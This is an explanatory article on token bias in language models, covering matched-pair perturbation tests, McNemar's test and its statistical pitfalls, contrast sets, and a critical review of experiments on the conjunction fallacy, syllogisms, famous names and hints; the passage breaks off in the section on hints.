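# Surface-token biases that predict reasoning failure in language models

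## What a token bias is

A token bias is a predictable shift in a language model's answers when someone changes particular words, names or numbers in a question but leaves its logic alone. An old brain-teaser about racehorses illustrates this. The task is to find the fastest three of twenty-five horses in as few races as possible, with no stopwatch and at most five horses per race. The answer is seven races. Five heats rank the horses within each group of five, and a sixth race ranks the five winners. The winner of the sixth race is the fastest horse, and only five others could still be second or third, so a seventh race among those five identifies the remaining two.

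Now put "bunnies" wherever the puzzle has "horses". Every step of the argument still goes through, and the answer is still seven. Yet when Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, gave GPT-4 and Claude the original puzzle alongside versions with other animals and other numbers, both models did significantly worse on the altered versions. (Their printed wording is a little muddled: it asks for the fastest three near the start and for the top five at the end. But a pair that differs only in the animal has the same muddle on both sides, so the muddle can't explain a gap between them.)

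Swapping the animal is a perturbation, a controlled change to a question to see whether the answer changes. The original and altered questions form a matched pair when they are given to the same model and scored together. The animal is a surface feature, a property of the wording that doesn't affect the right answer. Names are also surface features, as is the choice between two quantifiers that mean the same thing. Some surface features span a whole sentence. For example, a syntactic template is a recurring sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris" and "When was Waterloo" share a template (adverb, verb, proper noun) although they have no words in common.

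Changing the numbers in a problem can change the answer even when the logic stays the same. With thirty-six animals in races of six, the method that gave seven races now gives eight, so a tester has to mark each version against its own answer key.

### Tokens and next-token prediction

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Common words tend to be single tokens, and rare words may be split into several. The model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, adds it to the text and repeats. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives an example in which the text so far ends with "process of knowledge". The model then adds "acquisition", a comma, "justification", another comma, "and", and "understanding", one token at a time. Developers train the model on billions of words, adjusting its parameters to lower the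 loss, which measures how badly its predictions match real text.

That procedure does not distinguish good reasons for a prediction from bad ones. The horses puzzle is well known, and training text presumably contains many copies of it with "seven" nearby. A network could predict "seven" on those copies by representing the argument about heats and winners, or by making "seven" more likely whenever "twenty-five", "horses" and "races" occur together. Both methods work equally well on the copies, and their predictions differ only when someone changes the animal. The link between "horses" and "seven" is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but is not part of the task.

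Predicting tokens need not be shallow. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argues that the training task, the training text and the architecture together shape what a language model can do, and uses this to explain a series of failures. But the paper also considers it remarkable that statistical next-word predictors have any success with rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet.

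A model can write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. These steps become part of the text the model is continuing, so the final answer can depend on them. Jiang and colleagues asked for such steps by adding "Let us think step by step" to some prompts. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought without being asked, because its developers trained it to, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well. None of the nine models in the 2024 experiments was a reasoning model. They were OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, along with Claude 3, Llama 2 and 3, and Mistral Large, all now several generations old.

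Token bias concerns features of the prompt. Tokens in a chain of thought can also steer a model towards its answer, but that is a different subject.

### Why the direction matters

Jiang and colleagues define a model as having a token bias on a reasoning task if an observer can predict which way its output will shift when some or all of the question's tokens are changed systematically and its logic stays the same. A change is systematic if one rule produces all the altered questions, such as replacing every celebrity with an unknown person. In their experiments, the direction of the shift is whether the model does better or worse. The observer need not be able to predict any individual answer.

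Token bias requires errors in a consistent direction because a single pair, such as a model solving the horses problem and failing the bunnies one, could be an accident. Suppose a model answers a hundred matched pairs and gets only one version right in forty of them, which are called discordant pairs. If it fails the altered version in twenty of these and the original in the other twenty, it is unreliable, but the change of wording has no consistent effect, and its accuracy on the two sets is identical. If the split is thirty-six to four, the model contradicts itself just as often, but the imbalance needs explaining. Jiang and colleagues start from the assumption that a genuine reasoner may slip while carrying out the steps, but that its slips are random and so fall on both versions equally often.

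The predicted shift can also be an improvement. Many of their questions test the conjunction fallacy, which is the error of judging "A and B" more probable than "A" alone. Probability theory rules this out, since

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

and the last factor cannot exceed 1. In the best-known example, from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the reader learns that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared about social justice, and must say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. People tend to choose the feminist bank teller.

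In one question from the 2024 experiments, Taylor Swift is going on tour, and the model must decide whether it is more likely that her first show flops or that it flops but she eventually sells over a million tickets. The researchers expected models to do better with "Lauren" in place of "Taylor Swift", because the famous name makes the ticket sales easy to believe. The name affects how many tickets the singer is likely to sell, but not the right answer, since no name can make the longer option more probable than the shorter one. In another test, they showed the model a solved example before each question. They expected models to do worse when they replaced the Linda problem as the example with an equivalent one about a man called Bob.

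One of their six hypotheses fits the definition less well. It concerns arguments that attribute their premises to a respected source such as Bloomberg or MIT. The researchers tested for a shift in either direction, which can show that the wording affects a model's answers. But the shift would count as a token bias in the strict sense only if it kept the same direction in a repeat test of the same model on new questions.

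### Cues, wording and memory

A bias towards a cue is easy to confuse with two other problems, general sensitivity to wording and recall of a memorised answer.

General sensitivity is the broader of these. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys a large literature on models whose performance looks adequate but turns out to be unstable. Their answers change with the order of the information, the length of the prompt, a switch from first to third person, or a logically equivalent rephrasing. Rewording a question may change the answer, but one can't tell beforehand which rewording will help. This makes the model unreliable, but it isn't a bias unless the changes have a predictable direction. The distinction isn't sharp, because some of the effects in the survey do have a direction, such as anchoring, where information early in the prompt disproportionately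 influences the answer.

Recall is narrower than token bias. A model that has stored "seven" along with the horses puzzle can produce the answer without working anything out. One sign of this is that it still answers seven when the question is changed to thirty-six animals in races of six. A bias towards a cue, by contrast, can show up on questions no one has asked before. This is one reason Jiang and colleagues generated new logic questions by filling templates from lists of names, occupations, news stories and so on. In the Linda-and-Bob test, only the solved example was famous. The test questions were new, so a model could not have remembered their answers, though the familiar example might still have influenced its responses.

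The horses puzzle is harder to interpret. If the word "horses" makes the model recall a stored solution, then the cue and the memory are parts of the same failure, and a drop in accuracy when "horses" is changed to "bunnies" won't separate them. Looking at which wrong answers the model gives would help.

A token bias differs from the content effect, which is a change in how well a person or model reasons depending on a problem's subject matter rather than its logical form. For example, someone might argue that all roses are flowers and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly. This argument is invalid because the flowers that fade quickly might include no roses, but its believable conclusion makes the flaw easy to miss. The content effect here comes from a belief about roses, so it should persist under any rewording that keeps the conclusion plausible, whereas a token bias depends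 on the words themselves. Replacing a word often changes the subject matter too, so experimenters need further variants to tell which change lowered performance.

### Which changes should alter the answer

Arguments over whether models "reason" or "merely match patterns" quickly become vague. Experiments on token bias use a narrower distinction, based on which changes in the input should alter the output. On this view, a reasoner changes its answer when the logic of the question requires it but not when only surface details change, while a pattern-matcher's answer follows the surface details regardless of the logic. Jiang and colleagues take the idea that surface changes should not affect the answer from decision theory, where a principle of invariance requires that a rational agent's preferences not depend on how equivalent problems are framed.

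The other half needs a different kind of pair, in which the wording barely changes but the right answer does. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built thousands of test items on this idea for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). "The judge was paid by the actor" implies that the actor paid the judge. "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, although it also contains every content word in the hypothesis. A system that assumes a premise implies any hypothesis built from its words will answer yes both times. On the items where this and two related shortcuts give the wrong answer, the four systems tested mostly scored below 10%, while guessing would have scored 50%.

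A score that far below chance is good evidence of a shortcut, since a system that was only confused would score closer to chance. But the contrast is about behaviour, and people violate it too, as the Linda problem shows, so violating it does not by itself show that a model isn't reasoning at all.

### Before large language models

People have worried for more than a century that a right answer may come from the wrong source. In the early 1900s a German horse known as Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof, until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that he got 50 of 56 questions right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he couldn't. *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* says that Hans was responding to very subtle cues, such as head jerks, from the questioner and audience. Around 2018 researchers found that benchmarks for natural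 language inference also contained cues to the answers. Crowd workers had written many of the hypotheses, and they tended to use words like "nobody", "never" and "nothing" to write contradictions. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that never saw the premise, which should make the task impossible. It still labelled 67% of one large benchmark correctly, against 34% for always choosing the most common label. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) found that a similar baseline beat always choosing the most common label on six of ten datasets. They looked for "give-away" words by computing p(l|w) = count(w, l) / count(w), the share of word w's occurrences that came with label l. The best of the three full systems that Gururangan and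 colleagues retrained scored 93% on the items that the premise-blind classifier had solved and 73% on the rest. It still got most of the harder items right, which suggests that it used more than these cues. McCoy and colleagues named the shortcuts in advance and built a test set, HANS, with items on which each one must fail. In the training data, they found 2,158 examples that supported the word-overlap shortcut and 261 that contradicted it. When they added examples like those in HANS to the training data, the failures became less severe.

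## Detecting a bias with matched pairs of questions

Jiang and colleagues test for a token bias by comparing how often a model fails only the original question in a matched pair with how often it fails only the altered one. Most of the difficulty is in making pairs that differ only in the intended way.

### Generating the questions

Jiang and colleagues made new questions by filling in templates that fix the logic in advance, and GPT-4 wrote the connecting prose. In one template, Michelle is very hungry and finds nothing in her refrigerator. Option (a) is that she will buy food at the grocery store. Option (b) repeats this and adds "because", and GPT-4 supplies a plausible reason. Option (b) is a conjunction whatever the reason, so the researchers know the right answer before the question is written. They made 100 questions from each of six variants of the conjunction problem.

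They then applied one perturbation to a whole set of questions. In one experiment, they had GPT-4 replace the plausible ending with an irrelevant one to see whether models would do better without the distraction. In the Linda-and-Bob test, they changed only the solved example. A prompt with one solved example is called "one-shot", and a prompt with several (three here) is called "few-shot".

A program must be able to mark the answers, so the method suits yes/no and multiple-choice questions but not open-ended ones. It also requires models that follow instructions well enough to pick one of the options.

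### Counting the discordant pairs

Each matched pair has four possible outcomes. The model gets both versions right in n11 pairs and both wrong in n22. It gets only the original right in n12 pairs and only the perturbed version right in n21. McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only n12 and n21, the discordant pairs. The other pairs add equally to the accuracy on both versions, so they don't affect the difference. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which uses the test to compare two models on Yiddish text, notes that pairing also controls for item difficulty, which would otherwise blur the comparison.

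The null hypothesis is that the two kinds of discordant pair are equally likely. If so, each discordant pair is like the toss of a fair coin. With n* = n12 + n21 tosses, n21 should be around n*/2, with a standard deviation of √n*/2. The test statistic measures how many standard deviations n21 is from that expected value:

z = (n21 − n*/2) / (√n*/2) = (n21 − n12) / √(n21 + n12)

A positive z means the model did better on the perturbed versions, and a negative z means it did worse. Many papers report z² instead, sometimes with a small adjustment because counts are whole numbers while the normal curve is continuous. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), for example, uses the adjusted form, (|n12 − n21| − 1)² / (n12 + n21).

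The normal curve is an approximation that Jiang and colleagues recommend for more than ten discordant pairs. For fewer, they recommend the exact version of the test, which adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 items, where one method alone is right on eight and the other alone on one. The chance of a split at least as lopsided as 8 to 1 in nine fair tosses, in either direction, is 2 × (1 + 9)/2⁹, or about 0.039. The plain z statistic of 2.33 gives 0.020, roughly half the exact value.

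That calculation is two-sided, meaning it counts lopsided splits in both directions. Most of the tests in the 2024 experiments are one-sided, because the researchers predicted a direction and counted only shifts that way. A one-sided test makes a predicted shift easier to confirm, but it can miss a large shift in the opposite direction. When the researchers replaced "all" and "some" with synonyms, they expected models to do worse. Claude 3 Sonnet, prompted to think step by step, answered only the original correctly in one pair and only the reworded version correctly in twenty. The one-sided p-value was 1, so the table lists no rejection, although a two-sided exact test gives about 0.00002.

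Running many tests also produces false alarms. Nine models with six styles of prompt make 54 tests in one experiment, so a 5% threshold would produce two or three false alarms on average even if no model had any bias. Jiang and colleagues therefore apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/m, and rejects the null hypothesis for that test and all tests with smaller p-values. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the rejections to 5% or less, provided the tests are independent or positively related in a suitable way.

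Suppose tests on five models give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.041 and 0.20. Without correction, four would pass at the 0.05 level. The Benjamini-Hochberg thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so three pass. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-classification benchmark, uses the stricter Holm procedure, which limits the chance of even one false alarm. Two of the five models would pass under Holm.

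### From Linda to Bob

Each model in the Linda-and-Bob test answered 500 conjunction questions twice, once after each solved example. These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo without a request to think step by step:

| | Right after "Bob" | Wrong after "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Right after "Linda" | n11 | n12 = 110 |
| Wrong after "Linda" | n21 = 13 | n22 |

The model gave equally good or equally bad answers in the other 377 pairs. The statistic is

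z = (13 − 110) / √(13 + 110) = −97 / 11.09 ≈ −8.7

and the change in accuracy is

(13 − 110) / 500 = −0.194, a loss of 19.4 percentage points.

The loss doesn't depend on how the 377 are split between n11 and n22. If the two examples were equally helpful, this result would be like getting 13 or fewer heads in 123 fair coin tosses, which has a probability of about 10⁻²⁰, so luck is very unlikely to explain it.

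A report needs both the p-value and the size of the loss, because they measure different things. In the 20-item example above, the gap between the two methods was (8 − 1)/20, or 35 points, which is nearly twice the size of the Linda effect, but the p-value is only just below 0.05. With enough questions, even a small change in accuracy can have a very small p-value. If a model answered 100,000 pairs and the discordant ones split 1,100 to 900, z would be about 4.5, but the accuracy would have changed by only 0.2 points.

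It also helps to report how many pairs are discordant, meaning that the model got only one of the two versions right. In the experiment with irrelevant endings, Llama 2 70B with three solved examples had 205 discordant pairs out of 400, split 115 to 90 in favour of the perturbed versions. GPT-4 Turbo had only 39, split 38 to 1. Llama 2 was far less consistent between versions, but GPT-4 Turbo was more biased, with its accuracy shifting by 9 points compared with 6 for Llama 2.

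None of this shows that the name "Linda" caused the 19.4-point loss. The Bob example also has a different story, about a keen cyclist who studied environmental science, and lists the right answer second, where the Linda example lists it first. According to the templates in the paper's appendix, four of the five kinds of test question put the right answer first. A model that copied the answer's position from the example would therefore do well after the Linda example and badly after the Bob example, whatever the names were. Changing only the name would separate these explanations, as would swapping only the options in the Linda example.

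The 500 test questions differ, but every pair compares the same two solved examples. The tiny p-value is therefore strong evidence only that this Bob example helped GPT-4 Turbo less than this Linda example did. Supporting a claim about famous examples in general would require many unfamous ones, and the relevant sample size would be closer to the number of examples than to 500.

### Too few errors, and too much noise

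A model that makes almost no mistakes produces too few discordant pairs to test for a bias. With three solved examples, GPT-4o had only one discordant pair out of 400 in the experiment with irrelevant endings. Without a bias, that pair was equally likely to fall on either side, so the exact one-sided p-value is 0.5. The paper reports 0.159, which is the normal approximation for z = 1. To reach significance at the 5% level, a one-sided exact test needs at least five discordant pairs, even when all of them fall on the predicted side, and a two-sided test needs six.

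Jiang and colleagues reply that a larger sample might turn up more errors, and that GPT-4o's failures with other prompts are enough for their conclusion. But one discordant pair in 400 implies, with 95% confidence, that the true rate of discordant pairs is below about 1.4%, so the effect on accuracy can't plausibly be more than 1.4 points in either direction for questions and prompts of this kind. Calling the result "not significant" leaves out this limit, and the same description would fit a small experiment that could easily have missed a 20-point effect.

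Finding a small bias in a strong model takes a lot of questions. Suppose a model gets only the original right in 2% of pairs and only the perturbed version right in 1%. Detecting that difference with 80% statistical power (an 80% chance of finding it if it is real) would take roughly 2,300 pairs, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* compared different prompts on the same documents and could detect differences of about 0.35 points with 38,377 documents, but only 1.2 to 2.4 points with 1,001. Harder questions can also produce more discordant pairs, in which the model gets only one version right, but a bias on hard questions may not carry over to easy ones.

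A language model can also give different answers to the same question, because it assigns probabilities to possible next tokens and the software usually samples from them. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, a model that Anthropic released in July 2026, twice on the same 18 flawed items from one family of problems. The model rejected nine items the first time and eight the second, but its verdict changed on seven of the 18. Four of those changes were away from rejection and three were toward it.

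This noise adds discordant pairs on both sides and makes a real bias harder to see. The remedy is to ask both versions of each question several times and compare their success rates. An experimenter who asks 50 questions ten times each still has only 50 independent questions and should not enter 500 pairs into McNemar's test. Running the original against itself shows how many discordant pairs to expect from noise alone.

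### Preferences that look like reasoning

Some models favour one answer whatever the question. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on yes/no questions about words such as "probably", "might" and "must", with chain of thought off wherever the model allowed it. Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, scored 54.8% by nearly always saying yes. The paper therefore also reports a "competence floor", the lower of a model's accuracy on questions whose answer is yes and on questions whose answer is no. Always saying yes gives a floor of 0, and tossing a coin gives 0.5. Qwen3 0.6B got 0.095, and only nine of the 29 models scored above 0.5. Claude Opus 4.7 was one of them, at 0.57, but scores without a chain of thought are weak evidence of how well such a model does when it can work through the problem.

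A model's preference for one answer can interfere with McNemar's test. In the syllogism experiments of Jiang and colleagues, the right answer is always "no". A rewording that made a model more likely to say yes would lower its accuracy throughout, and the test would detect a consistent shift. That shift would meet the definition of a token bias, but it might have nothing to do with how the model handles "all" and "some". Adding valid syllogisms would reveal this, because a general lean towards yes would raise accuracy on those.

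A fixed preference for one answer can also prevent the test from detecting a bias. When given no solved examples, Llama 2 70B had no discordant pairs among 200 syllogisms. Both a flawless reasoner and a model that gave the same answer to every question would produce that result.

Refusals cause a similar problem. DeepSeek-R1 7B gave neither a yes nor a no to 61.5% of the prompts from Hasan and colleagues, who counted those responses as errors. Its accuracy appeared to vary by 13 points depending on whether the people in the question were going to a party, a meeting or a celebration. But the event mostly changed how often the model answered, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed near 52% whichever event was named.

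### Choosing the words to change

The experimenter has to guess which words matter before running the test. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that finding biases takes manual effort, and a null result for one word leaves every other word untested. Trying a hundred words and reporting only the largest effect would be no better, since one of them will show a large effect by chance. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* guarded against this by fixing its planned comparisons in writing before running the main set and labelling the rest exploratory. An experimenter can also look for suspicious words in one set of questions and test them on another.

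Even when changing a word changes a model's answers, the result needs a comparison, because any edit of that size might have done the same. *Compared to What?* (2026) proposes comparing each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes the same share of the tokens. Without this matching, an edit to 3% of the tokens will look harmless next to a paraphrase that alters 20%. The paper re-examined a medical triage study that had claimed effects of gender, and couldn't distinguish the gender edits from ordinary paraphrasing. For the Linda problem, the equivalent control would be a reworded example that keeps the name.

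Rewording a problem can also fail to disguise it. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compares classic probability problems with disguised versions, and stronger models sometimes named the original problem despite the disguise. A small performance gap between the two versions could therefore mean that the model reasoned well on both or that it recognised both.

### Keeping the cues and changing the answer

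All the tests so far keep the right answer the same and check whether the model's answer changes, so a model that gives every question the same answer passes them. The opposite design keeps the surface cues the same and changes the right answer, as McCoy and colleagues did when they swapped the judge and the actor. A rule that uses only those cues must give both questions in a pair the same answer, so it can get at most one right. If a pair counts only when both answers are right, the rule scores zero, however well the cues predict answers elsewhere.

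*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to ten existing datasets. Experts made small edits to real test items that usually changed the answer but kept most of the wording, including any misleading cues. For example, one sentence says that Colonel Collins "followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut". Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of the two events. An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets every item right. The experts made these edits without looking at a model's answers, so that the edits wouldn't be tailored to one model's weaknesses.

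The models of the time did worse on the edited items in all ten datasets. The accuracy of a system for classifying film reviews fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, and the system was consistent on 77.8% of the sets. The most revealing failure came from a grammatical parser that had to decide what a phrase beginning with "with" describes. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase describes the talks. In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes the demanding. The parser was consistent on only 17.3% of such sets, a weakness that ordinary accuracy figures had barely revealed. Gardner and colleagues concluded that it was mostly basing its choice on the words "demanded talks with" and ignoring what came next.

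The edited items might have been harder, so the researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets, with different people writing and answering the items. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points. The model had lost 15.1 points on the dataset where the researchers lost 6.8, so added difficulty may explain part of the model's loss, but probably not all.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin et al., 2026) uses a more tightly controlled version of the design on recent models. Its problems test whether a model can tell when it has enough information to act. In one, four residents rank four apartments, and the group wants the apartment whose worst ranking from any resident is the highest. One resident's ranking is incomplete. If the missing preference is between apartments 1 and 3, apartment 1 wins either way and the model should choose it. If it is between apartments 1 and 2, it determines the winner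 and the model should ask. A model that always asks when information is missing would get only the second version right.

The two questions in that pair still differ in which apartments the gap concerns, and a crude rule might use such differences. So Li and colleagues built a second collection in which selected features match exactly. Some of its problems involve giving each person one object they are allowed to have. A small example on the same principle has two versions. In the first, Ann and Ben may each have only the desk, and Cara may have the lamp or the chair. In the second, Ann may have only the desk, Ben only the lamp, and Cara the desk or the chair. Each person has the same number of options in both versions, and each object has the same number of possible owners, so counting options can't tell the versions apart. But the first is impossible, because Ann and Ben both need the desk,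 while the second works.

On 540 of these cue-matched pairs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got both decisions right 76.7% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 77.4%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 90.9%. A fixed rule that used only the matched features would have scored zero, so all three models must have used something else in most pairs. Many of the remaining errors depended on the instructions. When the researchers spelled out the required form of the answer, using identical wording for both members of each pair, the three scores rose to 98.3%, 87.2% and 96.7%. On the pairs with missing preferences, Astra's score rose from 43.9% to 97.8%. An experimenter who had used only the original instructions could easily have attributed those failures to the logic of the problems.

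A high score on such pairs doesn't confirm that a model has learned the distinction. Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets can only show a failure to learn it, because nobody can write every relevant variation. Li and colleagues matched only the cues they had thought of, so a model could be relying on a cue they missed.

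## Names, quantifiers and hints in logic problems

Jiang and colleagues ran six experiments on their nine models, each with a different kind of change to a logic problem and up to six styles of prompt. That makes 270 McNemar tests in all. Their discussion of the results sometimes claims more than their appendix tables support:

| Change to the problem | Pairs per test | Significant tests | Their summary |
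|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant ending in place of a misleading one | 400 | 51 of 54 | almost all |
| Bob example in place of the Linda example | 500 | 16 of 18 | every model got worse |
| Unknown person in place of a celebrity | 100 | 19 of 54 | all |
| Synonyms for "all" and "some" | 200 | 23 of 54 | most |
| Premises credited to reputable sources | 200 | 36 of 54 | about half |
| Hints added to the prompt | 800 | 36 of 36 | all |

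These counts include the correction for multiple testing. All the tests in one experiment reuse the same questions, so 51 significant results are much weaker evidence than 51 independent confirmations would be. For the hints, the main text gives 200 problems and a figure caption gives 800. The correct number must be 800, because several of the tests have more than 500 discordant pairs.

### Misleading options

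One of the printed examples is about Kai, a community leader of Pacific Islander descent who is passionate about preserving his cultural heritage. The model must say whether Kai is more likely to be a law enforcement worker, or a law enforcement worker who participates in cultural preservation organisations. In the altered version, the longer option has him learning to play the ukulele instead, which still has some connection to his background. According to the appendix, the 400 problems in this experiment came from other templates, in which the longer option adds a reason, a purpose or a second medical symptom. One template imitates a problem by Tversky and Kahneman about whether a convicted smuggler is more likely to have killed an employee, or to have killed an employee to prevent him from talking to the police.

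Without solved examples, GPT-4o got only the original right in 5 pairs and only the altered version right in 360. In the other 35 pairs, it got both versions right or both wrong. Its accuracy was therefore at most 10% on the originals and at least 90% on the altered versions. Mistral Large got only the original right in 8 pairs and only the altered version right in 388, so its accuracy was at most 3% on the originals and at least 97% on the altered versions.

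The low scores are far below the 50% that guessing would give. The models chose the longer option almost every time it made a believable story, and almost never otherwise. A rule of "pick the more believable story" would produce both results without any reasoning about probability. The high scores on the altered problems are therefore no better evidence of reasoning than the low scores on the originals.

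One solved example shrank GPT-4o's split to 0 against 33, and three shrank it to 0 against 1. Asking it to think step by step after three examples widened the split again, to 3 against 72. GPT-4 Turbo showed a smaller change in the same direction. The only other tests without a significant result were two on Llama 3 70B, and both leaned in the predicted direction.

This is statistically the strongest finding about the wording of the questions themselves, but it's doubtful that it concerns tokens. The researchers replaced one event with another, which changed what the story was about. Any wording of the believable ending might have had the same effect, which would make this a content effect.

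### What "Linda is a bank teller" means

The models may also have understood the options differently from the researchers. If a menu offers "soup" or "soup and salad", "soup" means soup without salad. Someone who reads the Linda problem the same way will take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not active in the feminist movement. They will then be comparing "A and B" with "A and not B" rather than with "A".

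Suppose there is a 10% chance that Linda is a bank teller, and an 80% chance that she is active in the movement if she is one. As written, the shorter option has a probability of 10% and the longer one 8%. On the menu reading, the shorter option has a probability of only

P(A and not B) = 0.10 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.02

so the longer option, still at 8%, is the right choice. It will be the right choice whenever B is more likely than not, given A. Now replace the feminist movement with some random hobby that 5% of bank tellers have. The menu reading gives 9.5% for the shorter option and 0.5% for the longer one, so the right answer has switched.

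A reasoner who calculates probabilities perfectly but reads "A" as "A without B" would behave much as GPT-4o did. Replacing a plausible event with a random one leaves the right answer unchanged only if "A" means A with or without B. The same problem affects the questions about celebrities, because Taylor Swift is likely to sell a million tickets after a bad first night and an unknown singer is not.

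The reply is that the probability rule holds however the model reads the statement. As written, "Linda is a bank teller" covers every kind of bank teller, so a model that implicitly adds "and not B" has answered a different question. This establishes which answer is correct, but not whether the model misread the statement or couldn't apply the rule.

The drop in GPT-4o's errors after one solved example fits both explanations, because an example can either teach the rule or show which reading the questioner wants. A direct test would be to write the shorter option as "Linda is a bank teller, whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", but none of the six experiments did this. The menu reading can't be the full explanation, because the Linda and Bob examples both make the intended reading clear, yet most models did much worse after the Bob example.

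### Famous examples and famous names

Jiang and colleagues report a consistent drop for all models when the Bob example replaces the Linda example, but two of the 18 tests don't fit. Without the instruction to think step by step, GPT-4o got only the question after Linda right in 14 pairs and only the question after Bob right in 18, so if anything it did slightly better with Bob. Llama 2 70B split 62 to 48, which was not a significant difference. The other 16 tests showed significant drops, some of them large. Mistral Large split 286 to 18, a loss of 54 points, and Llama 3 70B split 253 to 18, a loss of 47. Even GPT-4o lost about 8 points when told to think step by step.

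The example has a strong effect, but how much of it comes from the name is unknown, because the Bob example also has a new story and lists its options in the opposite order. Later accounts tend to leave out these other changes. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025), for example, describes the experiment as simply replacing the main noun in the prompt. The researchers' own captions can easily be read that way.

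The evidence on celebrities is much weaker than their summary suggests. They write that the results led them to reject all the null hypotheses, but only 10 of the 36 tests on the first six models in their table are significant, and 9 of the 18 on the other three. Significant results were more common when prompts had no solved examples (13 of 18 tests) than when they had some (6 of 36). Claude 3 Sonnet had the clearest result, with discordant pairs split 4 to 33. GPT-4o's discordant pairs split 3 to 19 without solved examples, and it had none with three examples.

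The effect may still exist in the other 35 tests, since a test with only 100 pairs will often miss a shift of five or ten points. The model did better with the unknown name in 47 of the 54 tests, as predicted, and worse in only three. These results could reflect a modest effect that fades once the model has seen a worked example. They might also reflect a quirk of the 100 questions, since all 54 tests share them.

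The horses puzzle tests the same hypothesis, but here the researchers expected the famous word to help, and it did. The counts appear only in a chart, not in the appendix tables, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Using only one original puzzle also limits how far the result generalises.

Changing the numbers can also change the puzzle's logic. The researchers require only that the number of animals be a square, which isn't quite enough to prevent this. With sixteen animals in races of four, five are still in contention for second and third place after the winners' race, too many for one more race.

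### "All", "some" and the names of universities

Jiang and colleagues tested whether models rely on the pattern "All…, Some…, Some…" by rewording invalid syllogisms. They changed "All roses are flowers" to "Roses are flowers", and "some flowers" to "a subset of flowers".

Several models did worse, as predicted. For Mistral Large without solved examples, 48 of 200 pairs differed in the predicted direction and none in the other. For GPT-4 Turbo prompted to think step by step, the split was 60 to 3. All six tests on Claude 3 Opus were significant, but none were for Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B or Claude 3 Sonnet, and 13 of the 54 tests leaned the other way. The researchers say the null hypothesis was rejected in most instances, with Llama 3 70B as the exception. But it was rejected in only 23 of the 54 tests, and three models were exceptions, so the finding applies to some models rather than to language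 models in general.

The synonyms aren't exact, either. In set theory the empty set is a subset of every set, so "a subset of roses fade quickly" is true even if no roses do, and the reworded argument becomes valid. Few people outside a logic class would read it that way. A bigger problem is that the test lacks valid syllogisms, so a model that answers yes slightly more often when the prompt contains "a subset" will appear to reason worse.

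The same difficulty affects the experiment on sources. The researchers took the reworded syllogisms and credited the premises to respected institutions. One premise became "In a recent publication by Bloomberg, it was noted that roses are flowers", and the claim about flowers that fade was credited to research from MIT. Two thirds of the tests were significant, more than the "about half" in the researchers' summary, but the effect went in both directions, with the models doing worse with the sources in 16 tests and better in 20. Without solved examples, GPT-4o split 63 to 2 in favour of the version without sources, while Claude 3 Sonnet split 0 to 49 in favour of the one with them.

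Jiang and colleagues conclude that models generally find the sourced premises more trustworthy and so overlook the fallacy. That could be right for GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, which account for all 16 losses, but it can't be right for the models that improved. Each model was at least fairly consistent. For example, all six tests on GPT-4o showed a loss and all six on Claude 3 Sonnet showed a gain. So one could predict the direction for a given model after seeing some of its results, but no general rule predicted it in advance.

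A follow-up that replaced reputable sources with ones like "the Daily Rumor" and an anonymous blog post gave a more uniform result. Both versions have the same sentence structure, so this comparison is cleaner than adding a source to a sentence that had none. Models did better with the disreputable sources in 49 of the 54 tests, including all 25 with significant results. GPT-4o, given one solved example, split 6 to 38 in favor of the disreputable sources.

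The simplest explanation is that a dubious source makes a model more likely to answer "no", which was the correct answer every time. The result is good evidence that the source affects the answer, but not that models follow the logic better when the source is the Daily Rumor.

### Hints

In the sixth experiment, the altered prompts contained hints. The weak hint was a statement that the question was "a Linda Problem" designed to explore the conjunction fallacy. The version for syllogisms referred to the syllogistic fallacy instead but kept the Linda Problem label. The strong hint for the conjunction problems was a long explanation of the fallacy, followed by an instruction to "consistently choose the option involving a single event".

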